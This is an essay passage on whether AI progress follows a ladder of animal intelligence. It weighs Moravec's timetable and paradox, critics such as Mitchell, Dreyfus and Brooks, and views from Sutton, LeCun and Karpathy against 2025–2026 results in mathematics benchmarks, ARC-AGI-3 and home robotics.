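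In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell objects to treating a chess computer's intelligence as continuous with a person's. She lists this first among four fallacies because it leads people to hail each success at a single task as a step towards general intelligence. She thinks the unexpected obstacle to general intelligence has always been common sense.

Her version applies to Genghis and to the image classifier, which each did one thing. It applies much less to a machine that could do everything a bee does, because that machine would learn, navigate, forage and communicate, and so would already have much of the range that narrow systems lack. The argument from insects is fallacious in this way mainly when someone claims that a machine has reached the level of an insect based on a single task.

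Dreyfus's objection is a reason not to infer the last step from the first, but it doesn't show that the early steps can't lead to the last. When most of the steps have been reached on schedule, there is better evidence about the next one than there was after the first. Language models fit his description badly. In 2020, GPT-3 usually got sums with five-digit numbers wrong. Five years later, its successors reached gold-medal standard on olympiad mathematics, largely through more data, more computation and further training with reinforcement learning. A critic could reasonably have applied Dreyfus's objection to GPT-3's arithmetic in 2020, but would have been wrong about what it would lead to.

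### Do animals form a ranking?

Another objection is that living animals don't form a single sequence from lower to higher. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued this in *Scala Naturae* (1969), criticising psychologists who compared fish, rats, cats and monkeys as if each were a stage on the way to the next. The ancestors of lizards and of mice separated more than 300 million years ago, and both lines have been evolving ever since, so a lizard isn't an early version of a mouse. The last common ancestor of insects and humans probably lived more than 500 million years ago, and much of what a bee's brain does evolved after that split.

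Moravec could accept all of this, because he ranked animals by the computing power of their brains, which can be compared whatever their ancestry. But he also needed abilities to follow the same order, and they often don't. Honeybees, for instance, passed a matching test across two senses that no non-human primate is known to have passed. A monkey has thousands of times as many neurons as a bee but could not direct its companions to a flower patch several kilometres away, as bees do.

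The ranking may still work for averages. Monkeys solve a wider variety of problems than mice by most reasonable counts, and people solve far more than either. The ranking works least well at the insect level, where the claims about machines began, because insects differ so much from mammals in their bodies and needs.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's other well-known idea, now called Moravec's paradox, seems to conflict with his timetable. He observed in *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests as well as an adult, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He explained that evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years improving perception and movement, while abstract thought is so recent that we aren't very good at it yet, and it seems hard only because it takes us effort.

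Some forecasters have argued that what a person has beyond a rat may be simpler to build than the rat. A rat is born with many specialised behaviours, perhaps thousands, which natural selection adjusted over tens of millions of years. People learn chess, law and physics with the same general machinery, so evolution can't have tuned it separately for each. A critic replied that language must need a large brain as well, because otherwise some insect would probably have evolved it.

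Moravec considered reasoning the easy part, but he put it last in his timetable because the reasoning programs of the 1950s could reason only about the symbols that programmers gave them. A fourth-generation robot would reason about what it had perceived and simulated for itself. Brooks made a similar argument from evolution. Both expected reasoning to be a small addition, but thought it had to be built on abilities that animals have.

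The paradox has also held up better for some abilities than for others. Recognising objects is one of the oldest abilities in Moravec's sense, yet the best networks were already outperforming people on most sets of altered pictures in 2021, four years before models reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad. If an ability's age determined how hard it was to build, the olympiad result should have come first. The supply of examples is probably a better explanation. The internet provided huge amounts of text and labelled photographs, but it contains no comparable record of touch, such as what a person feels when picking up a wet glass.

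### Squirrels, cats and ghosts

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, still thinks AI researchers should start with animal intelligence. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that if we understood a squirrel we would be "almost all the way there", and that language is only a thin layer on top. A squirrel learns from what happens when it acts, without a teacher to show it the right answer. Sutton doesn't think a system trained to imitate text learns this way, because it gets no feedback from the world when it is wrong.

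Yann LeCun compares machines with cats. In May 2024 he wrote that researchers needed at least the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before anyone worried about controlling systems much smarter than people. He has argued that a cat remembers, plans complicated actions and understands how objects behave, and that language models do these things badly or not at all. In an April 2026 lecture he called systems that manipulate language helpless in the physical world, which suggests that two years of progress had not changed his mind.

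The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks language models belong off the scale of animal intelligence. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he wrote that the leading laboratories are "summoning ghosts" rather than building animals. By ghosts he meant imperfect copies of humanity distilled from its documents. A baby zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has prepared its brain, whereas a language model is prepared by training on text. Karpathy allows that ghosts may become more like animals over time, or may become less like them and still be enormously useful, as aeroplanes are without flapping their wings.

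Others consider the comparison with animals irrelevant because what matters to them is whether a system can do valuable work. Some forecasters expect human-level AI to arrive before an accurate model of even a honeybee's brain, simply because nobody stands to make much money from such a model. On their view, the absence of an artificial bee shows only what companies have chosen to pay for. This is a good reason not to treat the lack of artificial animals as a failure, but it doesn't help to decide whether the abilities machines lack, such as handling objects, will be hard to add.

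### Mathematics before housework

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the model's results are hard to reconcile with the view that machines must reach a squirrel's level of intelligence before they can solve abstract problems. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, and its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems then in Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected set (97.6%), and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

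A sceptic can discount machines' success at mathematics because Moravec's paradox predicts it. That objection applies less to ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple interactive games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The games resemble the tests psychologists give to animals, and CheeseBench's text mazes, more than they resemble an exam. People can solve all of the games, but the best score among leading models was 0.5% in March 2026.

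Astra's score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it sees and remembers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports results from two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which includes features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's working record of the game. The Standard score is more than a hundred times the best score of six months earlier.

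Neither result required a body, and the evidence from robots is less impressive, though it is also older. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not trained in. They worked slowly and made mistakes, but tidying an unfamiliar kitchen is much closer to Moravec's general-purpose robot than vacuuming is. Brooks remained unconvinced, and argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that companies which train robots on videos of people at work are leaving out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, and video doesn't record what they detect. Robots may have improved a good deal since he wrote, but Astra's scores are not evidence either way.

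Machines and animals also differ in how long they retain what they learn. A bee that finds a good patch of flowers today will fly back to it tomorrow. A language model with frozen parameters can learn from the text and images in a session, but it loses what it learned when the session ends unless another program saves it. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points, which gives some idea of how much can depend on that surrounding software. Sutton and Karpathy both regard the lack of continued learning as a serious weakness. It matters less if saved notes are a good enough substitute, and Astra's higher score is weak evidence that they are for short games.

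Brittleness is the hardest of the sceptic's complaints to update. Romanou and colleagues found that harmful changes of wording lowered scores by six to nine points, but they tested models from 2025. In Bugaud's tests of April 2026, most of the leading commercial models usually failed to avoid a simulated shock, even though the best of them hardly ever failed a test of memory. Astra's scores aren't evidence that it has overcome either weakness, because a model can solve every problem in a set as written and still lose marks when somebody rewords them. The difference between the two harnesses isn't evidence of brittleness either, because what a player can remember of a game is highly relevant to winning it.

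### Which parts of the ladder failed

The results refute the idea that a machine must acquire an animal's abilities before it can reason about difficult problems. Moravec predicted that machines would reason abstractly in 2040, after they had learned like mice and planned like monkeys. Models now solve research-level mathematics problems, while robots in 2025 still struggled with the chores he expected them to do in 2010. Brooks was also wrong to think that language and reasoning had to wait until researchers had solved moving and reacting.

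Sutton and LeCun can answer that a system without an animal's understanding of the world isn't intelligent in the sense they care about, however much mathematics it does. They can define intelligence that way, but then the order of progress can't count for or against them, and "smarter than a cat" depends on how one weights proving theorems against leaping onto a shelf. On an ordinary reading, Sutton's claim that little would remain to be done after building a machine with a squirrel's intelligence has not been tested, because nobody has built one.

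Animal abilities did come first in another sense. Language models train on text written by people who could see, move and handle things, and that text is full of what they learned by doing so. A model can use this knowledge without acquiring it in the same way. The models' reasoning may therefore have depended on animal experience of the world, even though engineers did not first have to build machines with animal abilities.

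The forecasts based on computing power have a mixed record. Moravec and Bostrom predicted the hardware well, and systems that reason appeared roughly when the computing power Moravec thought matched a human brain became cheap. But neither man's estimate included training, which takes vastly more computation than running such systems, so the match is looser than it seems. Robots fit the theory less well. A robot with one modern graphics chip has a thousand times the computing power that Moravec thought a mouse-like robot would need. If hardware were the main obstacle, mouse-like robots should have been common for years.

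Forecasters also expected to use the date machines reached one level to predict when they would reach the next. There is almost no evidence on whether this works, because people disagree about when machines reached the level of insects, or whether they have, so the time from that level to the next can't be measured. Cotra's biological anchors forecast avoided this problem by starting from the human brain, and most of its error came from how it treated algorithms.

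Machines may next progress from human abilities such as language to the physical skills that animals have. Physical Intelligence's kitchen robots started from a network already trained on pictures and text from the internet, and the company reported that this training helped them handle unfamiliar objects. If the approach keeps working, machines will have learned language before physical skills, the reverse of the order that Moravec and Brooks expected. If it stalls for lack of data about touch, Brooks will have been right that handling objects is hard, though wrong about how hard reasoning is.
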